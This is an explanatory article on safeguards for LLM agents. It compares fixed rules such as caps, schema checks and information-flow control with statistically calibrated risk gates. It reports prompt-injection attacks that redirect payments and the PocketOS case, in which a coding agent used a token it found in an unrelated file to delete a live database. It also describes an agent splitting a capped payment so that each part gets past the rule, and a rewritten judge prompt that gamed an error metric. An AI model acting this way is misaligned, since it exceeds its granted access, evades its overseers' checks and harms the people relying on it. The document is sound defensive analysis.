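# Statistical safety guarantees for LLM agents in open-world settings, and why fixed rules miss unanticipated failures

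## What is an LLM agent in an open world, and how is it safeguarded?

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It can send an email, change a file, book a flight or pay a bill. Companies that give an agent such powers usually restrict it with fixed rules, such as a spending limit or a list of commands it may never run. A statistical safety guarantee instead puts an upper limit on how often the agent's actions turn out harmful, without listing the harmful actions. It holds only if future cases resemble the past cases the operator used to derive it.

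### How an agent acts

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes part of an agent when someone connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. In the loop that Anthropic documents for developers, the model reads the user's request and a description of each tool, then replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request that contains the name of an operation and a value for each of its named fields. Software outside the model executes the call and adds the result to what the model reads next. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call. For instance, an agent asked to fix failing tests may run the tests in its first turn, read two files in its second, edit one and rerun the tests in its third, and report in its fourth. A complete run, from request to final result, is called a trajectory.

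Between the model's request and its execution, the action exists only as a piece of data. Software can inspect it there and stop it.

The chance to stop an action matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a chatbot's wrong answer changes nothing until somebody acts on it, while an agent can itself do things that are hard to reverse, such as cancelling a flight. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into lookup tools, which only read, verify tools, which check something without changing it, and commit tools, which change the state of the world. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Leading models cancelled the flight before finding that there was no suitable seat, then reported that the rebooking had failed.

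Better judgment in the model would help, but that judgment is not yet reliable. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair but not on the other, which contains a single planted flaw that makes acting wrong. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the models stayed below 50%. Stronger models have come out since the study ran in the spring of 2026, but Liu and colleagues found that restraint was largely independent of skill at the tasks, so we can't assume that newer models have closed the gap.

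Few agent actions seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents its customers used. Of these, 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. These figures are rough because Claude did the labelling and some of the actions may have been simulations.

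### Closed and open worlds

How many problems a designer can foresee depends on the setting. In a closed world, the kinds of object, the possible actions and the rules stay the same, and the players typically know them all. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) gives the examples of chess and Go, in which both players see the whole board and know the rules and each other's goal. A chess program can still lose, but the rules cover every position it can meet.

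An open world is a setting where nobody can list every possible situation and failure beforehand. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) takes as its guiding hypothesis that "not every situation is knowable in advance", and illustrates this with a modified game of Monopoly. Normally, a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. If Boardwalk, one of the two most expensive properties, is recoloured a lime green found nowhere else on the board, its owner can build there at once, even though the building rule is the same. A program with a strategy for the usual board may miss this opportunity because it relies on a fact that no longer holds.

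Email, the web and a company's own systems are open in this sense. Suppliers merge and change banks, colleagues write ambiguous instructions, and strangers can write to the same inbox as everyone else. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's author label it as open-world, meaning it interacts with outside parties, or as confined to a closed domain. An unlabeled tool counts as open-world and potentially destructive.

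### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads them from a shared mailbox and, for each one, proposes a call to a single commit tool, pay(account, amount, reference). Each proposed call must satisfy three rules before it goes to the bank.

| Rule | What a payment must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Schema | All three fields are present; the account has the format of a bank account number, the amount is a positive number of dollars, and the reference is a short text |
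| Cap per payment | The amount is at most $5,000 |
| Cap per day | It is at most the 20th payment of the day |

The set of possible calls is nearly a closed world, with one operation and three fields. But whether a payment is right depends on a fact outside that set, namely whether the company owes this sum to the holder of this account. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) opens with the same job and describes one way it can go wrong. The agent takes the amount from an email, and hidden text in the email redirects the money to a new account.

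### Two families of safeguard

A fixed rule, or deterministic safeguard, always gives the same verdict on the same input. Schema validation checks that a tool call has the required fields, types and formats. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's documentation, a field called "limit" must be a whole number from 1 to 100, so both 250 and the word "many" fail. An action cap is a fixed limit on the size, number or rate of an agent's actions; Anthropic's kit for building agents has caps on turns and on spending. An allowlist blocks the agent from using or reaching anything not on the list, while a denylist blocks only what is on it. Permissions determine which actions may run unattended and which need a person's approval first. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model proposes an action, a checker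 with no language model inside it allows or denies it, and separate software executes the allowed actions. The invoice company could add an allowlist of bank accounts, but new suppliers contact the company every week, so it has chosen not to.

A score-based gate gives each proposed action a risk score, which estimates how likely the action is to be harmful, and compares the score with a threshold. The action runs if its score is below the threshold. If the score is above it, the gate abstains, meaning that it doesn't carry out the action and instead stops, asks or hands the case to a person. The score can come from a second language model, a classifier or something simpler. Rahman and colleagues score each field of a tool call by measuring how closely its value resembles the untrusted text the agent has read, then subtracting how closely it resembles the user's request. For example, an account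 number that appears only in a stranger's email would score high.

Gates like this are already in everyday use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one called auto mode in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A fixed allowlist and the user's own rules let routine actions through, and a classifier then allows or blocks each remaining action. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has published the classifier's error rates on test cases, which are useful but don't guarantee how it will perform on future cases.

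The threshold comes with a statistical guarantee only if it is chosen by a method that supports one. Conformal risk control, for example, sets the threshold from past cases with known outcomes. It assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling past and future cases together would not change their joint probability. In *Improving Decision-Making in Open-World Agents with Conformal Prediction and Monty Hall*, an early attempt with a related technique, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues used scores to narrow an agent's choice of tools to a set that contains the right one with high probability. They cited overconfident errors in healthcare and finance as their reason.

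Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, review both approaches and sensibly recommend first using an independently verified mechanism wherever one can block an error regardless of what the model proposes. Such a mechanism still has limits, since a filter "blocks only the violations its model can predict". For many requirements, no such mechanism exists or running it would take too many resources, but a calibrated threshold can still bound the risk. Their example is KnowNo, a robot planner. When a user's instruction is ambiguous, no checker can verify which action the user meant, so KnowNo scores the candidate actions, acts if exactly one clears the threshold, and otherwise asks for help.

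### Loss, risk and abstention

The statistical approach needs a numerical measure of harm, called the loss. For a payment, the loss is 1 if the company should not have made it (wrong account, wrong amount, nothing owed) and 0 otherwise. A finer scale would also work, such as the money lost as a share of the $5,000 cap, provided the loss stays between 0 and 1. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) also uses losses bounded in this way.

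The base risk, μ, is the average loss if the company carried out every payment the agent proposes. If clerks check 1,000 past proposals and find that 30 were wrong, the estimated base risk is 30/1,000, or 3%. The risk budget, α, is the highest average loss the company accepts. If the budget is 1%, the estimated base risk exceeds it, so the gate has to hold some payments back.

Write L for the loss a payment would cause, S for its risk score and t for the threshold. The gate executes a payment when S ≤ t, and the company wants

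E[ L × 1{S ≤ t} ] ≤ α,

where E stands for the average over future proposals and 1{S ≤ t} equals 1 if the payment runs and 0 if the gate abstains. A payment held back therefore adds nothing to the loss. Imagine a threshold at which the gate holds back 100 of the 1,000 proposals, 24 of the wrong ones among them. Six wrong payments go through, and the average loss is 6/1,000, or 0.6%.

The formula above averages over all proposals, while Kotte averages only over the outputs that the gate lets through. The difference is small here, since Kotte's average is 6/900, or about 0.7%. But if the gate held back 900 of the 1,000 proposals and still let six wrong ones through, the formula above would again give 0.6%, even though 6% of the payments actually made were wrong. A reader therefore needs to know which average a guarantee limits.

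Abstention also creates work, because a clerk now has to check all 100 payments that were held back, 76 of which were in order. How much this protects the company depends on how carefully the clerk checks. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 143 (13.6%) stopped a clearly dangerous command that the experimenters had slipped into one prompt. The testers may have cared less because they were not working on their own projects, and a clerk who sees only the doubtful cases may check more carefully than a programmer who sees every command. Even so, the loss of 0 that the formula assigns to an abstention is an idealisation whenever a tired clerk can still approve a faulty payment.

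### A payment that passes every rule

On Monday a furniture supplier sends an invoice for $4,200, and the agent pays it. On Thursday the supplier's bookkeeping software, which has not yet matched the payment, sends a reminder with a different document number. The agent mistakes the reminder for a new invoice and proposes to pay $4,200 to the same account, with the new number as the reference.

The call passes the schema check because all three fields are present and in the right format. The amount is under $5,000, and it is the seventh payment of the day. The account belongs to the supplier and there has been no attack, but the company doesn't owe the money. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a checker for agents' actions, distinguishes whether a call is well-formed from whether it is permitted, which may depend on the records behind the tool and on what the agent has already done. The company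 could ban paying the same reference twice, but that rule would miss this case because the references differ. A ban on paying the same sum to the same account twice in a month would catch it, but would also block payment for the second of two genuine orders for the same amount.

The rules in force cap the loss from a mistake like Thursday's payment at $5,000, and the loss from a whole day of such mistakes at $100,000. They don't guarantee anything about how often such mistakes will happen. A score-based gate might also let this payment through, because the supplier is familiar and the sum is ordinary. The open question is what anyone can guarantee about payments that are wrong in a way no rule describes.

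## What do fixed rules guarantee?

A fixed rule can guarantee that a particular kind of action never happens, which is a stronger guarantee than statistical methods offer. For example, the invoice company caps each payment at $5,000. If the bank accepts payments only from the software that checks the cap, no single payment above $5,000 leaves the company, whichever model runs the agent and even if a stranger has deceived it.

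### The exact guarantee

Write c for a proposed call and s for everything the gate can read when the call arrives, such as the company's records and the list of earlier calls. Let V be the set of pairs (c, s) that break the rule. The gate computes

g(c, s) = reject if (c, s) is in V, and allow otherwise,

and the software behind the gate executes a call only if the answer is "allow". Then no call that breaks the rule ever runs. The proof takes one line: a call that runs has passed the gate, and a call that has passed the gate is not in V. Nothing in it refers to the model, so the guarantee needs no calibration set, no exchangeability and no probability.

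Security engineers call such a gate a reference monitor. *Agenra* (2026) presents one for agents. The functions in its core have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The monitor blocks forbidden calls "even when the agent deliberately proposes them", but only if every relevant action passes through it. An agent that can also log in to the bank's website escapes the cap. The agent must also have no way to edit the policy or issue its own approvals. The records must be right too, because a compromised directory can supply a wrong address while the monitor applies its rule correctly. The monitor also can't enforce a requirement that nobody put in the policy.

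Such a gate can only forbid actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) traces this limit to Schneider (2000), which showed that a monitor that watches a program and stops it can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. "The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" is not a safety property. A gate that refuses every payment would satisfy every prohibition the company could write, but it would leave valid invoices unpaid.

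Some agents write out their whole plan before acting, so a checker can examine every path through it in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, then looks for a path that breaks a requirement. One requirement is that a security agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. If some path leaves a ticket open, the checker returns that path and the LLM revises the plan before any tool runs.

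### Schema checks

Schema validation is the weakest kind of rule because it checks only the call, but it can still catch many errors. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a checker on 9,930 shell commands, the typed instructions that programming agents send to an operating system. A fifth of the commands were valid. The rest were split equally among four kinds of error: broken syntax, nonexistent programs, invalid long-form options, and invalid short-form options.

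Two of the checks are exact. The shell's parser tests whether the syntax is valid, and a lookup confirms whether the program exists. Together they caught every syntax error and every nonexistent program, which made up half of all the errors, and never rejected a valid command. The check on options is partial because it compares each option with an incomplete list extracted from the program's help text. Adding it raised detection to 95.8%, but also caused the checker to reject 10.0% of the valid commands. All 198 false alarms were caused by real options missing from the extracted list.

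Althoubi therefore lets the exact checks block a command and the partial one only warn. If the partial check also gives no warning for one ambiguous class of option, false alarms drop to 7.0%. Detection does not fall, but it could not have, because the test contained no invalid options of that class. The 50% and 95.8% figures also depend on the groups being equal in size, and real agents may make these errors in quite different proportions.

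How much a rule can check depends on the format of the action. Althoubi also compared ways for an agent to specify a change to a file. If the agent identifies lines by number, the checker has nothing to compare with the file. When the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, 99.1% of such edits silently overwrote the wrong lines. If the agent quotes the text it wants to replace, a strict checker rejects the edit unless the quotation matches exactly one place in the file, and no such edit changed the wrong place. In both experiments, the checker established only that the computer could carry out the action as written, and a valid command can still delete the wrong file.

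### Caps

A cap on the size of a payment can also be checked from the call alone, but a cap on the number of payments requires a record of earlier payments. The invoice gate has to keep a count for the day, and it has to check and update that count in one step. Otherwise, if two calls arrive together, the gate could read a count of 19 for both and let both through.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, 2025) placed fixed limits on a GPT-4o-based agent that set the price and advertising budget of a simulated online shop each week for a year. The rules kept the price high enough above the $50 unit cost to leave a 15% margin, and never above $150. They also capped advertising at $5,000 a week and limited how fast the price and the budget could change. When the agent proposed a value outside these limits, the software replaced it with the nearest allowed value, so a proposed price rise of 60%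 became one of 50%.

Akarlar then wrote the rules in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely, and ran a model checker on them. It examined 174 million states, 7.6 million of them distinct, and found no violation. The checker tested this formal description rather than the program itself, and covered four price changes and six advertising budgets per week. The result probably holds for other prices, because the software clips every number the same way, but it is not a proof about the shop's whole system.

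Without the rules, the agent broke the constraints 82.7% of the time when told to pursue volume, 11.5% when told to pursue margins, and 8.7% under balanced instructions. With the rules, the rate was zero in all three cases. Akarlar calls the volume scenario adversarial, though it involved a one-sided instruction rather than an attacker. The table gives the year's profit for both versions and for a third, Chimera, which has the same rules plus a module that forecasts how a price change will affect profit and customers' trust.

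| Instruction to the agent | Model alone | Model with rules | Chimera (rules and forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | $1.34 million | $1.69 million | $1.89 million |
| Pursue volume | −$99,000 | $658,000 | $1.52 million |
| Pursue margin | $1.62 million | $1.69 million | $1.96 million |

The rules turned a loss into a profit, but under the volume instruction the shop still earned only 43% of what Chimera earned. The model kept proposing deep discounts, and the rules kept raising the price to the lowest they allowed, so the shop sold at barely viable prices all year without breaking a rule. The figures seem to come from one simulated year each, in a simulator built for the project, so the exact amounts matter less than the pattern.

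A longer list of rules may still not exclude everything its author wanted to exclude. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy with 24 rules and many allowlists and exemptions, and acknowledges that writing such a policy is error-prone. Its tool takes the policy, a starting state and a description of a bad state, then tries either to prove that no sequence of calls leads from the starting state to the bad one or to find a sequence that does. Describing the bad state can be easier than writing 24 correct rules.

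### Checks against records

A gate that reads the company's records can sometimes check whether a payment is due, which no cap can do. If the invoice company required every payment to match an unpaid purchase order, the gate would block Thursday's duplicate payment for the furniture, because Monday's payment had already settled the order. It would also block payment of the electricity bill, which has no purchase order.

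*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured what such gates achieve on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The model is supposed to follow the airline's policy document, but the tools don't enforce it. They carry out any well-formed call, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking without getting an error. With GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, 78% of observed failures likewise produced no error.

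Reddy and colleagues added four gates. Each is a short piece of code that reads the proposed call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One gate blocks cancellations that the fare rules forbid, one checks baggage charges, one blocks changes to the number of passengers, and one stops the agent from changing a record it hasn't read. Over 250 runs, five for each of 50 tasks, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

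About four-fifths of the 12.4-point overall gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate intervened. Success rose by 19.2 percentage points on those tasks. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. Weighting the two groups by size gives the overall gain, 0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 = 12.4 points.

Two negative controls support the same explanation. In the benchmark's retail part, the tools already reject forbidden calls, so adding gates should not help. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a coding error in a gate. On a second benchmark, BFCL, a gate that checked whether each call matched an existing tool was never triggered in 200 tasks, and the success rate barely changed.

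All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were correct, but only two of the baggage gate's 42 were. A fixed rule is guaranteed to be enforced whether or not its author understood the policy, so a wrong rule reliably blocks legitimate work.

A good gate is especially useful when someone lies to the agent. In one task, a customer makes false claims to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one without them, because the gate checks the database, not the customer's claims. But a rejection gives the agent no guidance on how to finish the task. In another task, the agent kept repeating the forbidden call and failed all five runs.

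The gates also helped GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, which rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. However, this experiment was run only once, and the margin of error on the improvement extends almost to zero. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead, which avoids needless refusals but suspends the guarantee, so this design would not suit a payment system.

A gate can also check the history of a run. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses rules about combinations of actions, such as blocking network access after the agent has read sensitive data, even if each step would be acceptable alone. The rules classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the score shows little more than that the code does what they intended. The policy engine in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) supports rules that depend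 on which messages and approvals led to an action.

### Information-flow control

The most powerful fixed rules, known as information-flow control, track where each value came from. They address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, without relying on the model to resist those instructions. Extra training and detection software make the model less likely to obey, but *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study whose attacks got past more than a dozen such defences.

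Each piece of data is labeled trusted or untrusted. For example, the user's request is trusted and the text of an incoming email is untrusted. Data derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is. A rule can then block a tool call with real consequences unless both the decision to make it and the fields that matter are trusted.

A second set of labels protects secrets by recording who may read each item. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one file, and Bob, Carl and Dana may read another, then only Bob and Carl may read a text that draws on both. The gate stops the agent from sending that text to anyone else.

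Applied naively, the labels would soon stop an agent from acting, because once the model has read a single email, everything it writes is labelled U. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, avoids this by using two models, as Nikolaou and colleagues explain. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an address. The privileged model never reads those values, so hidden instructions can corrupt a value but not the plan. The gate checks the value's label before each call.

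The programmer Simon Willison first proposed the two-model design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the system after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" against prompt injection.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system built at Microsoft. Its planner may read untrusted text when it has to, but can then no longer make some consequential tool calls. The planner can also ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the text. The answer is a single bit, too small to carry an attacker's instructions, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

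They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data. An unprotected GPT-4o agent carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy check switched off and none with the check on. (The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three, which Costa and colleagues examined and judged not to be real breaches.)

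This protection reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. Without attacks, the unprotected agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, while FIDES completed 52.5%. On office tasks, they completed 75.0% and 59.0%, respectively. Better models seem to reduce the loss, since replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, according to *ConfGuard* (2026).

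Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to fixed rules, because nobody should let an unprotected agent act without asking a person first. In their tests with o3-mini, an agent that sought approval for every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average to finish the benchmark. FIDES completed about as many tasks with only 18.8 approvals, because it asked only when a call failed the policy check. Asking less often is an advantage if the person approving is as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

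The guarantee covers only direct flows of data, a property called explicit secrecy. The agent's choices can still reveal secret information. If it emails one colleague when a secret figure is high and another when the figure is low, anyone who sees which email was sent learns whether the figure is high or low. Costa and colleagues deliberately left this gap, because closing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action once the agent has read a secret.

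One of the example rules in *CaMeLoT* forbids sending money if untrusted text has influenced the recipient or the amount. At the invoice company, both come from an email, so the rule would block every payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that four independently built systems have trouble with the same few cases, including one where the user tells the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document. It describes these cases as a limit of information-flow control itself, because the user has asked for the influence that the rule forbids.

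The company could take the account number from its own supplier register, which counts as trusted, and only the amount from the email. That would defeat the attack Rahman and colleagues describe. But a person would have to enter each new supplier, and the register would not help if the agent misread a genuine reminder.

### Checks on what tools return

The rules so far inspect what the agent sends. An agent can also go wrong because a tool returns a false result, and fixed checks can catch some of these results too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found that 11 of 15 public research databases respond to some plausible mistakes with a normal-looking but wrong answer. For instance, a database may ignore a misspelled filter and count every record. In the worst case, the resulting count was 691 times too large.

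In the main experiment, seven models had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The researchers planted faults in the catalogue's software, such as making it ignore one of the conditions. Without protection, the models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs.

Their safeguard, SilentGuard, uses an identity that holds for any correct count:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

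Suppose 120 records concern mice, and 30 of those concern the liver. A catalogue that ignores the liver condition returns 120 for "mouse and liver", 120 for "mouse and not liver" and 120 for "mouse". The first two counts should add up to the third, so at least one of the three must be wrong. The software that runs the agent's calls makes the two extra queries itself, and if the counts still don't add up after a second try, it withholds the original count from the model.

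SilentGuard reduced wrong answers to 1.7% by abstaining. In 95.8% of the faulty runs, the final answer was that the count could not be determined, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Accuracy on tasks without faults stayed at 84.9%.

The software had to withhold the suspect count, because when it showed the model the count with a warning, 70.1% of the answers were still wrong. Three versions of GPT-5.6 also went wrong in 70.2% of faulty runs without protection, and in 0.5% with SilentGuard.

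Like Althoubi's checker, SilentGuard blocks only on exact checks. It also has checks learned from past responses, such as that a certain field is always positive, but these can raise false alarms, so they only trigger a warning.

Agents recover more easily from errors they can see. Dip and colleagues also gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real databases. Compared with no protection, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised right answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. A plain schema check did just as well alone. It rejected any filter name that the database doesn't list, so the agent received an error it could act on instead of a believable number.

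After fixing the design of SilentGuard, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the safeguard on them without a model. Wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. SilentGuard withheld the count whenever the identity failed, so all 53 remaining wrong counts came from faults that left the identity true.

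## Why does a list of rules leave failures uncovered?

Fixed rules stop all actions that break them, and only those, so harmful actions that break no rule get through. At the invoice company, Thursday's duplicate payment for the furniture passes every rule. The company can add rules to catch more such payments, but it can't tell from the rules alone how many it still misses.

### Harm inside and outside the rules

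The base risk μ, the average loss if the company made every proposed payment, has two parts. As before, V is the set of pairs (c, s), a call and the information the gate can read, that break a rule. Then

μ = E[ L × 1{(c, s) in V} ] + E[ L × 1{(c, s) not in V} ].

The first term counts harm from actions that break a rule, and the second counts harm from actions that pass every rule. A gate that enforces the rules reduces the first term to zero but does not change the second. Suppose 12 of the 30 wrong payments among the 1,000 past proposals were over the cap or had a malformed account number. The gate would block those 12, but the other 18 would still go out, for an average loss of 1.8%, which exceeds the company's budget of 1%.

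The gate's log would record the 12 rejections. The other 18 would look like any other approved payment, and the company could find them only by comparing its payments with what it owed, so a log with few rejections is not evidence that few wrong payments get through.

Experiments by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, illustrate both terms. An LLM agent sold goods to simulated buyers, and software checked each of its proposals before it took effect. In one experiment, the seller without these checks broke hard rules, such as a minimum price, in 88% of 50 negotiations with hostile buyers. With the checks, no violation got through. Another experiment measured violations of a broader policy, which also covered promises to reveal private data and attempts to settle outside the platform. Enforcing only the hard rules left a violation of this policy in 57.0% of negotiations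 with hostile buyers. The experiments used different models, and the second seller had deliberately weak instructions, so a normal seller would probably do better. Still, a seller can follow every listed rule and often violate the policy behind them.

The formula also treats the agent's proposals as fixed, but a rejection can change them. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice for $840 as $8,400. The cap blocks the payment, so the agent splits it into two payments of $4,200. Both pass, which moves the harm from the formula's first term to its second.

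### How harm gets past every rule

Sometimes the call alone doesn't show whether it will cause harm. No rule or risk score based only on the call's three fields can distinguish Thursday's duplicate payment from payment for a genuine second order.

Rules that check text have the same problem. One of the hard rules that Shi and colleagues used rejects any message that contains words such as "password" or "credit card", or that contains a long number and mentions a card or an account. It can block a message in which a seller promises never to ask for a password, and miss one in which a seller promises to send the login details later.

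A gate can read records too, but only those that somebody has connected to it. If the chairs arrive broken and the warehouse sends them back, the purchase order in the accounts is still open, so a gate that matches payments to orders lets the agent pay for chairs the company no longer has. Connecting the warehouse's records would fix this case, but not one where a manager agreed a discount by telephone.

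Harm can also come from a combination of steps that are each allowed. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the system. If both spend their full amounts at once, they exceed the budget by $5,000, although neither has broken a rule. Sterling lets the agents only propose actions, and a single component that reads the whole state decides whether to allow them. Sterling proves that this component preserves every declared rule.

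The invoice company has the same problem if a supplier splits a $9,000 bill into two instalments to stay under the cap. A limit on each supplier's monthly total would catch that, but only if somebody thought to add it. Anticipating every combination gets harder as an agent has more tools. An agent that takes ten steps with 20 tools can use them in 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, different sequences. Model checkers like the one in *CaMeLoT* can search very large numbers of paths, but they check only for outcomes that somebody has described as bad.

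Sometimes nobody anticipated the failure. Suppose a Canadian firm buys one of the company's suppliers and starts to bill in Canadian dollars, using the same dollar sign. The agent reads "$4,200" and pays 4,200 US dollars, which is too much. The payment still passes the rules, because the account is right, the amount is under the cap and the goods have arrived. The company had no reason to add a currency field to its payment tool before that invoice came.

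Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a real case of this kind. An LLM judge rated software quality from 1 to 5, and a second LLM kept rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any ratings, and the program that read its output silently filled in a 3 every time. Because the reference scores were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions. Every component had worked as designed, but nobody had thought of the default value in the error-handling code as part of the measurement.

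### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it hit a problem with a credential. It found an API token, a digital key that lets software use an online service, in an unrelated file. It used the token to send one request to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, to delete a storage volume, which held the live data.

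The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours, Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, at first believed three months of bookings were gone. Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

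Crane's post, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, says PocketOS had created the key only to add and remove web domains and had no idea it could also delete data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the key had access to the whole account, the broadest level Railway offers, and concedes that Railway's token-creation process didn't make the choice of level obvious. The accounts are compatible because Crane describes the key's intended use and Abdelwahab describes its actual permissions. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when critics objected that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it".

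PocketOS had written safety rules into the agent's project settings. These were apparently instructions to the model that no software enforced, so they were not fixed rules in the sense used here. Afterwards, the agent produced a "confession" listing the principles it had violated. Live Science cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so the confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

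The table considers what each type of fixed rule would have done with the request.

| Rule | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Schema validation | No. The request was well-formed |
| Cap on the number of actions | No. One request was enough |
| Denylist | Only if it covered Railway's delete operation inside a web request. A ban on the usual commands for deleting files would have missed it |
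| Allowlist | Yes, if it left out Railway's API, which an agent that deploys software may need |
| Narrower key | Yes, if the key worked only in staging or only for domains |
| Approval for destructive actions | Only if the person asked had noticed that the volume was live |
| Check against records | Yes, if the gate had looked up which volumes held live data |
| Information-flow control | Probably not. No outsider was involved, and PocketOS's own files would normally count as trusted |

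A narrower key might not have helped. Abdelwahab lists keys for an account, a workspace or a project, which can be limited further to one environment. These levels restrict where a key works, but apparently not which operations it can perform there. A key for managing the live site's domains would have needed access to the live project, so it might still have been able to delete the database.

Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion. When people deleted a volume on the dashboard, it stayed recoverable for 48 hours. But deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. The safeguard therefore failed the condition that *Agenra* sets for any such gate, that every relevant action must pass through it.

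The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents fail in ways nobody could foresee. Deleting the wrong database is a familiar accident in computing, and several simple rules would have prevented this one. But the people involved had not foreseen how it would happen. An agent working on a test task found a key meant for domains and used it on live data. People who design safeguards have to anticipate both harms and the ways they can happen, which are far more numerous.

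### Older versions of the problem

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, called this difficulty the qualification problem. *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy proposed assuming that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts, and withdrawing the conclusion if a new fact contradicts it. A gate that allows every call outside V relies on a similar assumption, but it can't reverse a payment the bank has already made.

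In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield draw on economics to compare specifying an AI system's goal to drafting a contract. Contracts always have gaps, because the parties can't foresee every event, find it too costly to describe them all, or couldn't prove to a court that one had happened. Contracts work anyway because law and custom fill the gaps. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, whereas a robot rewarded only for moving boxes gets no reward for avoiding it. LLM agents learn much of this custom from their training text, which is probably why they handle most unlisted cases sensibly, though PocketOS's agent shows that they don't always do so.

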